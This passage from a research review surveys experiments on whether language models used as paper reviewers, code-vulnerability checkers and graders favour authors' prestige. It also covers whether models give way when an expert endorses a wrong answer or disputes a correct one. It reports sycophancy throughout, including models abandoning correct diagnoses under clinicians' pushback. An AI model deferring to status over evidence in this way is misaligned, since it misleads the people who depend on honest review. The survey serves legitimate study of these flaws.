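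An expanded version of the study, by Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), used 330 papers from 110 journals and four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All four rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than the same papers without an author. All except Claude 3.5 Haiku also favoured famous economists, but they gave top women a smaller boost than top men. GPT-4o mini gave top male economists 0.39 points more than anonymous authors on a six-point scale.

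The two versions report different results for anonymous papers. In the first, GPT-4o mini scored them 0.73 points lower than papers by lower-ranked economists, but there were only 30 anonymous submissions. In the second, which had 330, papers with random names did no better than anonymous ones. The second result suggests that the models were responding to fame and not just to the presence of a name. It is also another reason to be cautious about the drop in rejections that Howell and colleagues found when they named an author.

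Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, tested how an author's whole CV affects the scores a model gives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral 8×7B and two sizes of Llama 3 scored abstracts on ten criteria, such as the clarity of the research question and the strength of the conclusions. The models then scored the abstracts again with an invented CV added, either impressive or unimpressive. In a separate experiment, Sajeva and Merialdo put a famous researcher's name on the abstract.

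An unimpressive CV changed scores more consistently than an impressive one or a famous name, and it usually lowered them. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral fell the most, and the smaller Llama model was the least affected. If this holds for full reviews, removing praise for eminent authors would leave much of the problem in place, because AI reviewers would still judge unknown authors more harshly.

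The design probably exaggerates some of these effects. Many abstracts already had the top score, so the researchers looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. If adding any text to the prompt moved scores up or down at random, the highest-scoring abstracts would have little room to rise, so their average would fall. The lowest-scoring ones would tend to rise for the same reason. The researchers could have checked for this by adding irrelevant text of the same length as the CVs.

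### Two experiments that found no effect

Of these studies, only Alharbi's measures whether the author's identity changes which flaws a model catches. The two models it audited, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found only about 12% of the planted errors in an ordinary review. The errors included numbers in the abstract that contradicted the results, conclusions that reversed the findings, and descriptions that didn't match the figures.

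The models were much better at catching some errors than others. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant despite a p-value of 0.08, and Qwen caught 28%. Neither caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell as a network got deeper when the tables showed it rose.

The audit covered 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each appeared with no authors listed, with authors from highly ranked institutions, and with authors from invented institutions that sounded small. For versions without planted errors, average scores were nearly identical across the three author conditions.

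| Model | No author | Prestigious institution | Invented small institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

The odds of catching a planted error were 1.09 times as high when a paper listed a prestigious institution as when it listed no author, and 1.04 times as high when it listed an invented institution. Neither difference was statistically significant. If a model caught 12% of errors in anonymous papers, the published p-value implies a plausible range of just under 12% to about 15% for papers from prestigious institutions. Prestige is therefore unlikely to have caused a large average drop in the number of errors these two models caught.

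Shen, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, also found no preference for prestigious institutions. They gave five openly downloadable models 200 papers and asked them to guess which of four ranking groups each paper's journal belonged to. The answers hardly changed whether a paper came from the US National Institutes of Health, the Walter Reed Army Institute or no named institution.

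This was a weak test of prestige because Walter Reed, which came last in the citation ranking the researchers used, is a well-known centre for medical research. The models were also poor at the task, choosing the right group at most 35% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The researchers contrast their result with human reviewers and with an older study of GPT-3.5, in which a more prestigious affiliation raised the model's acceptance rate for abstracts by 1.7 percentage points. The increase was 12.5 points in an earlier study of people.

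### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the effects are on the same scale. The table below gives rough estimates of how much an author's standing added to a score out of ten. All are for GPT-4o mini except those from Alharbi. The estimates for Macharla Vasu and colleagues use accepted papers and assume that the higher rating was one point higher, as in most of the examples they print. The estimates for Howell and colleagues assume a paper that scores seven out of ten.

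| Comparison | Source | Approximate advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious or invented small institution | Alharbi | 0.05–0.06 |
| Harvard and Stanford, or less prestigious counterparts | Howell and colleagues | 0.04–0.07 |
| Leading or lower-ranked university | Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 0.09 |
| Senior investigator or undergraduate | Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 0.18 |
| Harvard or no university named | Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 0.21 |
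| Top-ranked or lower-ranked economist | Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 0.38 |
| 100 top publications or none | Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 0.43 |

The difference that Alharbi treats as no effect is about the same size as the one Howell and colleagues call a penalty. With 80,000 named responses for each task, Howell and colleagues could detect a difference that Alharbi, with 165 papers, could easily miss. Both studies may therefore show that institutional prestige has a very small effect on scores.

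The author's personal record seems to matter more than their university. A long publication list or a famous name raised scores by about 0.4 points, several times as much as most of the differences between universities. The two experiments that found no effect didn't vary the author's record, seniority or fame, so they don't contradict those results.

The scores in Alharbi may also have been too uniform to reveal much about deference. As noted earlier, they varied little with a paper's quality, so they may not vary with its author either. The test of error detection has a similar weakness. If a model never notices reversed trends, a famous author's name can't make it notice fewer of them. A better test of deference would use flaws that the model usually catches.

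Inventing the less prestigious institutions may also have weakened the contrast. A model can have associations, fair or unfair, with the University of Lagos from its training data, but not with a university that doesn't exist. But this can't explain why papers attributed to real prestigious institutions did no better than anonymous ones.

Differences between models probably matter, but they don't fully explain why the studies' results differ. Llama 3.3 70B favoured MIT and Harvard in the expanded economics study but showed no clear preference in the transplantation study, so the task or the choice of institutions must have affected the result. In tests by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, models from Alibaba and Mistral, which also developed the two models Alharbi used, also favoured leading universities.

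### Whether the reviews leave out flaws

Most of these experiments measured scores or recommendations, which can't show what happened to a particular criticism. The comment counts from Howell and colleagues are a little more informative, but a fatal error and a misprint each add one to the count. If a model replaced "the control group is invalid" with "the introduction could be shorter" when the author was at Stanford, the number of comments would stay the same.

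Alharbi checked for specific flaws, but counted an error as caught if the review identified where and what it was. A review could pass this test and still describe the error as minor because the author was eminent. The audit also varied only the institution, so it can't show whether a model catches fewer flaws in the work of someone with 100 publications or a Nobel prize.

The models are also old. Four of these experiments use GPT-4o mini, which was released in July 2024, and none includes a model released in 2026. The results also show no clear trend from which to predict how newer models behave. In the tests by Sajeva and Merialdo, the smallest model was the least affected by the author's identity, but in those by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B favoured senior investigators less often than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

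## Evidence from code review and grading

Code gives a more direct test than papers, because researchers can take functions with known security holes and count how many a model catches. In one experiment, five openly downloadable models caught many more holes when the prompt described the author as a beginner, but the number of sound functions they wrongly flagged rose by about as much. The description of the author affected three commercial models much less. Grading offers weaker evidence, because students are rarely experts.

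### The same functions under different authors

In June 2026, Shahriar and colleagues reported testing eight models on 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. Each model said whether a function was vulnerable, gave a line number and explained its verdict in at most ten words. The researchers changed only the sentence about the code's author, using two pairs of descriptions.

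In the first pair, which concerned security, the author was either the team's principal security engineer, who had worked at Google's Project Zero, a well-known group that hunts for security holes, or a newly hired graduate. In the second pair, which concerned performance, one author was a long-time contributor with thousands of accepted patches that made the program faster. The other was a first-time contributor whose earlier open-source work had been rejected for inefficiency and memory bottlenecks.

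For the five open models, recall was on average 18.5 percentage points higher for the graduate than for the security engineer, and 24.2 points higher for the first-time contributor than for the long-time one. The false positive rate rose by almost the same amounts, 19.1 and 23.1 points. The table gives results for the first pair. Each cell shows the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged, followed by the share of harmless functions it flagged.

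| Model | Security engineer | No author | New graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83.9% / 83.5% | 91.3% / 90.8% | 96.6% / 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.4% / 34.0% | 52.2% / 49.4% | 56.0% / 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19.1% / 17.1% | 32.6% / 27.9% | 35.9% / 33.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 44.6% / 41.8% | 39.3% / 38.2% | 66.2% / 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 64.1% / 63.7% | 81.6% / 83.1% | 87.6% / 88.7% |
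| GPT 5.2 | 94.0% / 90.3% | 90.1% / 86.0% | 89.6% / 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.2% / 79.5% | 73.1% / 63.5% | 82.5% / 77.9% |

The two figures rise and fall together, so the author's standing changed how readily the models reported vulnerabilities but didn't make them better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob.

The table also shows that the models were poor at this task even when no author was named. Llama 4 flagged about 91% of both the vulnerable and the harmless functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, flagging vulnerable functions almost 10 points more often than harmless ones, but naming either author cut that gap to less than 5. Many of these verdicts were close to guesses, which an author's job title can easily sway, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a reviewer that clearly recognises a flaw.

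A comparison of different kinds of flaw supports this reading. Some flaws have a recognisable pattern, such as code that releases the same memory twice. Others, such as a divisor that could become zero, require the reviewer to follow the program's logic. The author's description changed recall by an average of 8.6 points for the first kind and 17.0 points for the second. The change was 5.0 points for memory released twice and 24.3 points for division by zero. This fits the earlier argument that an author's record matters less when the evidence in the work is plain.

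GPT 5.2 sometimes reached the correct verdict without finding the flaw. It called nine vulnerable functions safe when the prompt named the graduate or no author, but vulnerable when the prompt named the security engineer. Its explanation identified the real problem in only two of the nine, was partly right in two more, and was clearly wrong in five. One of those five functions could crash if its input contained duplicate names. GPT 5.2 missed this and reported a memory error that didn't exist.

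### Trust in the senior author

With the security descriptions, four of the five open models departed from their no-author results mainly when the author was the engineer. Mistral's recall fell by 17.5 points for the engineer and rose by 6.0 for the graduate, so about three-quarters of the gap came from trust in the engineer. The share was similar for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek, and a little over half for Llama 4. For these models, a warning not to look down on junior developers would not address most of the problem. The exception, Qwen3 Coder, flagged more code with either author than with none.

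The performance descriptions often had the opposite effect. Llama 3.3 caught 52.2% of the vulnerable functions when no author was given, 39.4% with the long-time contributor and 85.3% with the first-time contributor. But the first-time contributor's description mentions rejected work and memory problems as well as inexperience. The models may have taken it as a hint about the code, so the 24-point average doesn't isolate how they treat newcomers.

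Shahriar and colleagues also tested the models on vulnerable functions in Java and Python. With the security descriptions, the open models' recall was higher for the graduate, by an average of 14 points in Java and 12 in Python. Those collections contained no harmless functions, so we can't tell from them whether false alarms rose too.

### Commercial models and hidden changes

GPT 5.2 tended to flag more code when told the security engineer wrote it. It caught 23 vulnerable functions only under the engineer's name and 5 only under the graduate's. The difference went the same way in Java and Python. But when the researchers repeated the C and C++ test three times on a smaller set of functions, the difference was not statistically significant, and it reversed at a setting that reduces randomness in the model's answers. The engineer's description may have led GPT 5.2 to check the code more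 closely, but the model also flagged more harmless functions.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, recall in C and C++ differed by only 0.7 points between the engineer and the graduate, but the verdict changed on 27 vulnerable functions. Claude caught 12 of them only when the author was the graduate and 15 only when the author was the engineer. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that nearly cancel out. Some of the changes may be chance, because any randomness in a model's answers can change its verdict on a borderline function even when the prompt stays the same. In Java, by contrast, Claude's recall was 9.7 points higher under the engineer's name.

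Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the open models, but more weakly. Its recall was 3.8 points higher for the graduate.

### Author standing compared with task wording

The same experiment varied how the prompt described the job. One pair of prompts differed in the consequence they stressed, either that recognising safe code prevents needless delays or that missing a vulnerability can lead to a security breach. Another pair differed in the task, which was either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify possible violations. The table shows how many percentage points higher recall was with the less reassuring prompt in each pair.

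| Model | Graduate, not engineer | First-time, not long-time contributor | Breach, not delays | Find violations, not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.6 | 45.9 | 35.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 | 11.2 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | 1.1 | 21.5 | 11.5 |
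| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 5.6 |

The wording shifted all eight models in the same direction. It affected the commercial models far more than who the author was. A company that uses one of them should probably worry more about a line in its standard prompt than about authors' job titles.

Of the two stated consequences, the reassuring sentence about delays lowered recall by an average of 25.4 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach hardly changed it. In the other pair, asking for violations raised recall by 16.1 points and asking for verification lowered it by 3.5. False alarms again rose and fell with recall.

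The effect of an author's title can be unfair even if it is smaller than that of a badly worded prompt, because the prompt affects reviews of everyone's code, while the title changes the review for only some authors.

### Whether the shift is bias or evidence

A model that flags more of a graduate's code might be sensibly using what it knows about graduates. Shahriar and colleagues reply that reading harmless code more carefully would find nothing wrong, so the false positive rate shouldn't rise. This is a good argument against the idea that the models read the graduate's code more carefully, but they could still be using the author's record as evidence, which would increase both true and false alarms.

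Data on human reviewers suggest that seniority may carry some information. Murphy-Hill and colleagues analysed more than two million code reviews at Google and found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of heavy pushback than junior ones. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which people reviewed identical code and only the author's displayed job title changed. A rough comparison of the two studies suggests that bias could explain about a third of the difference at Google. The rest could reflect better code, different tasks or something else the Google data don't capture.

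Even if the models' expectations were accurate, a security hole is usually serious enough to mention when it is only fairly likely, so it makes sense for the author's record to affect the reviewer's stated confidence rather than whether it reports the hole. The models rated their confidence as high, medium or low, but the researchers extracted only the verdict, location and explanation, so it isn't clear whether confidence changed too.

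A company could also leave the author's name out of the prompt. Shahriar and colleagues did not test this, but they note that the name is easy to remove and adds little to a review. The description of a code change is harder to do without, because it may explain what the code is meant to do.

### Comments about an expert or a beginner

A comment in the code can also state the author's standing. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect solutions to programming problems, spread evenly over five languages. They put a comment at the top of each program saying that an expert or a beginner had written it, then asked six models whether the program was correct.

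The table shows results for four of the models, averaged over the five languages. The first figure is the share of incorrect programs the model rejected, and the second is the share of correct programs it rejected.

| Model | No comment | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5% / 13.5% | 57.4% / 12.2% | 65.9% / 18.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.5% / 56.2% | 88.7% / 55.6% | 94.7% / 70.5% |
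| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.2% / 20.3% | 65.0% / 19.2% | 69.3% / 23.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4% / 34.0% | 79.6% / 35.8% | 85.6% / 46.3% |

These models could tell correct programs from incorrect ones much better than those in the security experiment, but a comment mentioning a beginner still lowered their threshold for rejecting a program. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose by about 6 percentage points for incorrect programs and 5 points for correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 6 points for incorrect programs and 12 points for correct ones, which made it less accurate overall.

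The expert comment made little difference, whereas in the security experiment, trust in the engineer caused most of the gap in several models. The wording of the comments may explain some of this contrast. Many of the beginner comments not only signaled low standing but also warned directly that the code might be wrong, for example by saying that "the code can't be trusted to be correct".

The plain comment "correct code" had a much stronger effect than the comments that mentioned an expert, even though those also included a promise that the code was right. With the plain comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 63% of incorrect programs, down from 79%. Perhaps a claim that a master programmer guarantees the solution looks suspicious, but the experiment didn't test this.

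Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases for each Python problem and work through them before giving a verdict. The effect of the beginner comment almost disappeared, but the expert comment still raised the share of correct programs the model accepted by 3.6 percentage points. Accuracy on programs without comments fell from about 72% to 67%. The model reasoned about the tests but never ran them, so this is a weak form of direct check.

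### Choosing between two programs

A sign of authority can improve a reviewer's accuracy if it happens to accompany the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave models pairs of answers to coding tasks, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was better. The researchers always attached a favourable note to the first answer in each pair. The table gives the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, at choosing between two programs.

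| Note about the first program | First program correct | Second program correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% |
| Written by a well-known AI model | 66.1% | 38.7% |
| Refined version of the other program | 86.9% | 16.8% |

With the handbook note, the model chose the first program more often, but its judgement did not improve. Averaged over both positions, its accuracy was 52.6% without a note and 51.0% with the handbook note, both close to guessing. An auditor who attached the note only to correct programs would wrongly conclude that it improved the model's judgement.

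The handbook note moved a somewhat better judge, Qwen3-4B, by only about four points on the same task. Its effect was larger when the answer was hard to find. When the second program was correct, the note lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 96.2% to 93.4% on easy program repairs and from 54.5% to 42.7% on hard ones. These figures are less reliable because Qwen3-4B often failed to answer in the required format. The handbook note describes the program's approach, not its author. The note about a well-known AI model comes closer to describing an author's standing, and it had a smaller effect.

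Zhao and colleagues also report results for a GPT model, with the notes attached only to correct answers. Its overall accuracy changed by the same amount as Qwen3-4B's, to two decimal places, for all 11 kinds of note on all three tasks. Two separate models would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the GPT results shouldn't count as independent evidence unless the match is explained.

### What grading studies can show

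Few grading studies vary how senior or expert the student is said to be. The closest is an experiment by Warr, described in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025). Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 the same piece of student writing with different descriptions of the student, including whether they attended a public or an elite private school. The marks changed subtly with the student's race, social class and schooling. An elite school signals standing much as a famous university does, but ChatGPT 3.5 is several years old.

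Earlier marks could also expose the model to a student's record. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that previous grading in the same conversation biased the marks for graduate students' reports on research papers. It recommends grading each submission in a separate session.

Knowing about the student doesn't always bias a grader, because a mark often depends on what teachers expect at that level. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared marks from models and people on essays, including 6,482 by learners of English. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B marked the learners' grammar about one point lower than people did, but marked how well their essays held together only 0.12 points lower. The prompts didn't give the students' age, educational level or first language. Kucia and colleagues suggest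 the model may therefore have held learners to the standard of an ideal native speaker.

A teacher can reasonably give the same essay a higher mark if a beginner wrote it than if a professor did, but should list the same grammatical errors in both cases.

### Polished style as a sign of expertise

Phrasing can affect marks even when the prompt contains no information about the student. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, trying to keep the content the same. Two models marked every version from 1 to 10. The prompt included an instruction not to penalise grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

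| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The models barely penalised style in mathematics and programming. Only one of those twelve comparisons was statistically significant, in which Qwen gave mathematics answers with non-native phrasing 0.40 points less. In mathematics, this may be partly because the models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, leaving little room for differences.

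Another possible explanation for the essay results is that the essays differed in quality. It is easy to put "x = 4" into slang without changing the answer, but an informal version of an argument may be vaguer or less persuasive. Jadhav and colleagues wrote the answers and set the reference marks themselves, so nobody independently checked that the essays were equally good.

If the penalty is real, models may treat polished style as a sign of expertise. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models learn to link formal language with good content because papers, books and reference works use it, while slang is common in casual posts. Specialists write many of those papers and books, so a model could also learn to link formal language with expertise. A smooth, confident paragraph would then affect the model much as a job title does. The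 model would be more likely to treat the content as correct and might accept a doubtful claim.

The larger effect in essays fits this idea, because an essay's quality is harder to check than a sum. It also fits a simpler explanation, that models treat informal language as a fault in an essay, as many teachers do, without assuming anything about the writer. Models also don't always favour what a person would call polish. When Moon and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with random strings of 24 letters, models usually became more willing to call the program correct.

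An experiment could separate these explanations by varying style and stated expertise independently. If informal language lowers marks because it makes the writer seem inexpert, the penalty should shrink when the prompt says that a professor wrote the essay. If the model penalizes informal language regardless of who wrote it, the penalty should stay the same. The answer matters for blind review because removing an author's name does not remove their style. A leading researcher who writes in a second language could still be rated below a less knowledgeable but more fluent one.

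### When strictness breaks a grader

Telling a model to be strict, an obvious remedy for lenient reviews, can go badly wrong, as a September 2026 study of exam marking shows. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had also marked each exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. With a neutral prompt, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points. That comparison slightly favours the model, since averaging two people's marks removes some of their individual errors.

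The neutral introduction asked for a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The researchers then replaced it with one that told the model to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and never to give partial credit if the task didn't run correctly. With the harsh introduction, 14 of 17 open models gave marks that differed from the human marks by at least 8 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave essentially every student zero.

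The word "harsh" had little effect. When the researchers replaced it with "fair" but kept the two instructions about withholding credit, Mistral still failed to grade. When they kept only the opening sentence about being harsh, the three models they tested moved by less than two points. The ban on partial credit alone made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral stop grading.

The ban also contradicted the marking scheme, which awarded partial credit. Sometimes the model gave a zero even though its written explanation listed the parts the student had got right. The researchers checked two sets of results by hand and found this in 20% and 43% of the submissions given zero. This is another reason to check a review's criticisms separately from its score. The conflict between the ban and the marking scheme doesn't explain every failure, though, and some models marked everyone down.

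The harsh prompt affected commercial models less. On the same exam, it raised the average error from 1.86 to 2.75 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.43 to 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Claude Opus 5.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the harsh prompt made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, so added severity sometimes cancelled the error, but this doesn't mean they had become better at judging the work. An instruction that corrects a lenient reviewer on one kind of task may make it unfair on another.

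Light fine-tuning (a small amount of further training) largely fixed the problem. Habibullah and colleagues trained five open models on about 3,900 answers from the two exams, using the average of the two human marks as the target. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They then tested the models on answers from students whose work they had not used in training.

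| Average error on new students | Before training | After training | Difference between two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision exam | 5.54 | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| Machine learning exam | 7.95 | 3.41 | 5.19 |

The training also made the models much less sensitive to the prompt. Before training, the harsh introduction raised the average error of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the computer vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81 points. After training, none of three severe introductions raised any of the five models' errors by more than 0.32 points on either exam. A lenient introduction could still shift one model by up to 1.81 points.

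Training on one exam usually improved marking on the other, so the models seem to have learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. But both exams came from the same university, and the study didn't vary the information the models received about the students. It shows that training can make a grader resist an instruction to be harsh, but the same training may not help it resist the influence of an author's reputation. The models also learned to agree with human graders, so if those graders had favoured fluent or well-regarded students, the models would probably have learned to do the same.

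## What models do when an expert states credentials or disputes the criticism

In most of the experiments so far, the author was identified by a name or job title attached to the work. In a conversation, a user might also mention being a professor, report what another expert thinks, or reject a criticism the model has made. A credential usually has little effect when users simply state their own, but more when it belongs to someone else or accompanies a challenge to the model's answer. Most of the evidence comes from exam-style questions, which have an answer key, while disputed criticisms in a review seldom have one.

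### When another expert backs a wrong answer

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 openly downloadable models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question they added one line saying that a person of a given rank thought a particular answer was correct, without giving a reason. There were four ranks, which in medicine ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. In most cases, the more senior the person endorsing a wrong answer, the more accuracy fell.

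The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Without an endorsement, it answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Person endorsing an answer | Wrong answer endorsed | Right answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 | −12.7 |
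| Third-year medical student | −3.3 | −4.9 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 | +11.6 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 | +38.1 |

Most of the loss came at the last step, from resident to physician. The model also did worse when a student endorsed the right answer, as if the student's support counted against that answer.

Some models didn't follow the pattern. On the same medical questions, Qwen-2.5-14B became more accurate when anyone below a physician endorsed a wrong answer, and its accuracy rose by 18.1 points when the endorser was a first-year student. On the mathematics questions, Qwen-2.5-14B and Phi-4 did better when someone endorsed a wrong answer than when there was no endorsement, even if the endorser was a professor. A wrong hint shouldn't help, so perhaps the extra line made these models more likely to answer in the expected form. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics didn't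 decline steadily as the endorser's rank rose.

The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so models that normally reason at length seem to have had no chance to do so. A follow-up, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), found that three small models gave way in proportion to rank, and that letting them reason reversed the effect only partly. Neither study tested the largest commercial models.

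### When users claim the expertise themselves

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2025) seems to contradict these results. In its experiment, users stated a wrong answer before asking a multiple-choice question, and the seven models, all small, adopted that answer 63.7% of the time on average. It made little difference whether users described themselves as beginners or experts. The researchers report a difference of no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model, although their detailed results show 7.2 points for Pythia 6.9B. The other six models agreed slightly less with experts than with beginners.

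A comparison in the same paper helps resolve the conflict. The researchers also rewrote the descriptions in the third person, so that the wrong opinion was someone else's. The table shows how often each model adopted that opinion.

| Model | User is a beginner | User is an expert | Other person is a beginner | Other person is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
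| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

The models followed users more often than third parties. But in the first four models, expertise made an opinion more persuasive only when the expert was a third party. This agrees with the endorsement study, where the expert was always a third party.

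The labels are a less convincing explanation because they had an effect in the third person, even though another language model wrote them and some are odd, such as "a Capable in Econometrics". Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, also found little effect with plain wording. They put more than 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, including Llama 4 and Gemma 4. The users in these tests asked the same thing and differed only in the expertise they claimed, whereas the professor and student in *Pushback in a Haystack* made different requests. The models' accuracy varied by at most two percentage points depending on whether users called themselves experts in the subject, experts in something else or non-experts.

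When the user instead reported that "an expert in this area" had given the wrong answer, accuracy was 16 points lower than with no opinion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first compares experts with non-experts and the second compares an expert's opinion with none. Still, of the 21 ways the researchers presented a wrong answer, only "we think", which attributes the opinion to the model as well as the user, lowered accuracy more than citing the outside expert.

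The position of the claim may also contribute, since Wang and colleagues put it before the question and Mammen and colleagues put it after. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it made all five tested models defer more, by up to 9.9 points.

A user's own credentials matter more when the user challenges an answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials in which a user made a false medical claim. When the user included the claim in the question, five open models endorsed it in 2.0% of replies to laypeople and 2.9% of replies to physicians. This small gap is consistent with the results from Seo and colleagues. When the user instead disputed a correct answer the model had already given, the models gave in to laypeople 5.1%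 of the time and to physicians 9.0% of the time.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B abandoned 9.8% of its correct answers for laypeople and 20.8% for physicians, while GPT-OSS-120B hardly ever gave way to anyone. Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-72B gave way most often to medical students, so their deference didn't simply increase with rank.

### When a clinician disagrees with a diagnosis

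*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models and an old one on 308 patient cases, each with five possible answers. In the first experiment, the model received the case together with a clinician's answer. For cases where that answer was wrong, the table shows first how often the model still gave the right answer, then how often it adopted the clinician's.

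| Clinician | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 70.2% / 5.9% | 74.1% / 6.6% | 79.4% / 5.6% |
| Resident | 68.7% / 6.9% | 72.2% / 8.3% | 81.7% / 5.7% |
| Attending physician | 69.1% / 9.1% | 71.1% / 10.1% | 80.2% / 7.6% |
| Domain specialist | 64.9% / 16.7% | 70.9% / 9.9% | 74.9% / 14.9% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a specialist's wrong answer almost three times as often as a student's. Their accuracy fell by only about half as much as their agreement rose, because when they agreed with the specialist, they would often have given a different wrong answer otherwise. Seniority had a smaller effect on Qwen3.7-plus.

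The models also undervalued good advice from juniors. When a medical student gave the right answer, accuracy fell by 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with no advice. The same answer from a specialist raised their accuracy by 10.1 and 8.8 points. An AI reviewer that behaved this way might reject a sound defence of a paper because a student offered it.

In another experiment, GPT-4o chose a diagnosis, and a clinician then said it was wrong and proposed a different one. The researchers varied whether the clinician mentioned their professional standing and whether they gave an argument.

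| What the clinician offered | Right diagnosis abandoned | Wrong diagnosis corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Only a different answer | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Professional standing | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Professional standing and an argument | 38.7% | 97.8% |

The argument mattered far more than the clinician's standing. The arguments for right answers came from the set of cases, and GPT-4o itself had invented the ones for wrong answers. The real arguments swayed the model much more, but it still gave up nearly a third of its correct diagnoses when given false ones. A model that ignored job titles would still be easy to mislead with false arguments.

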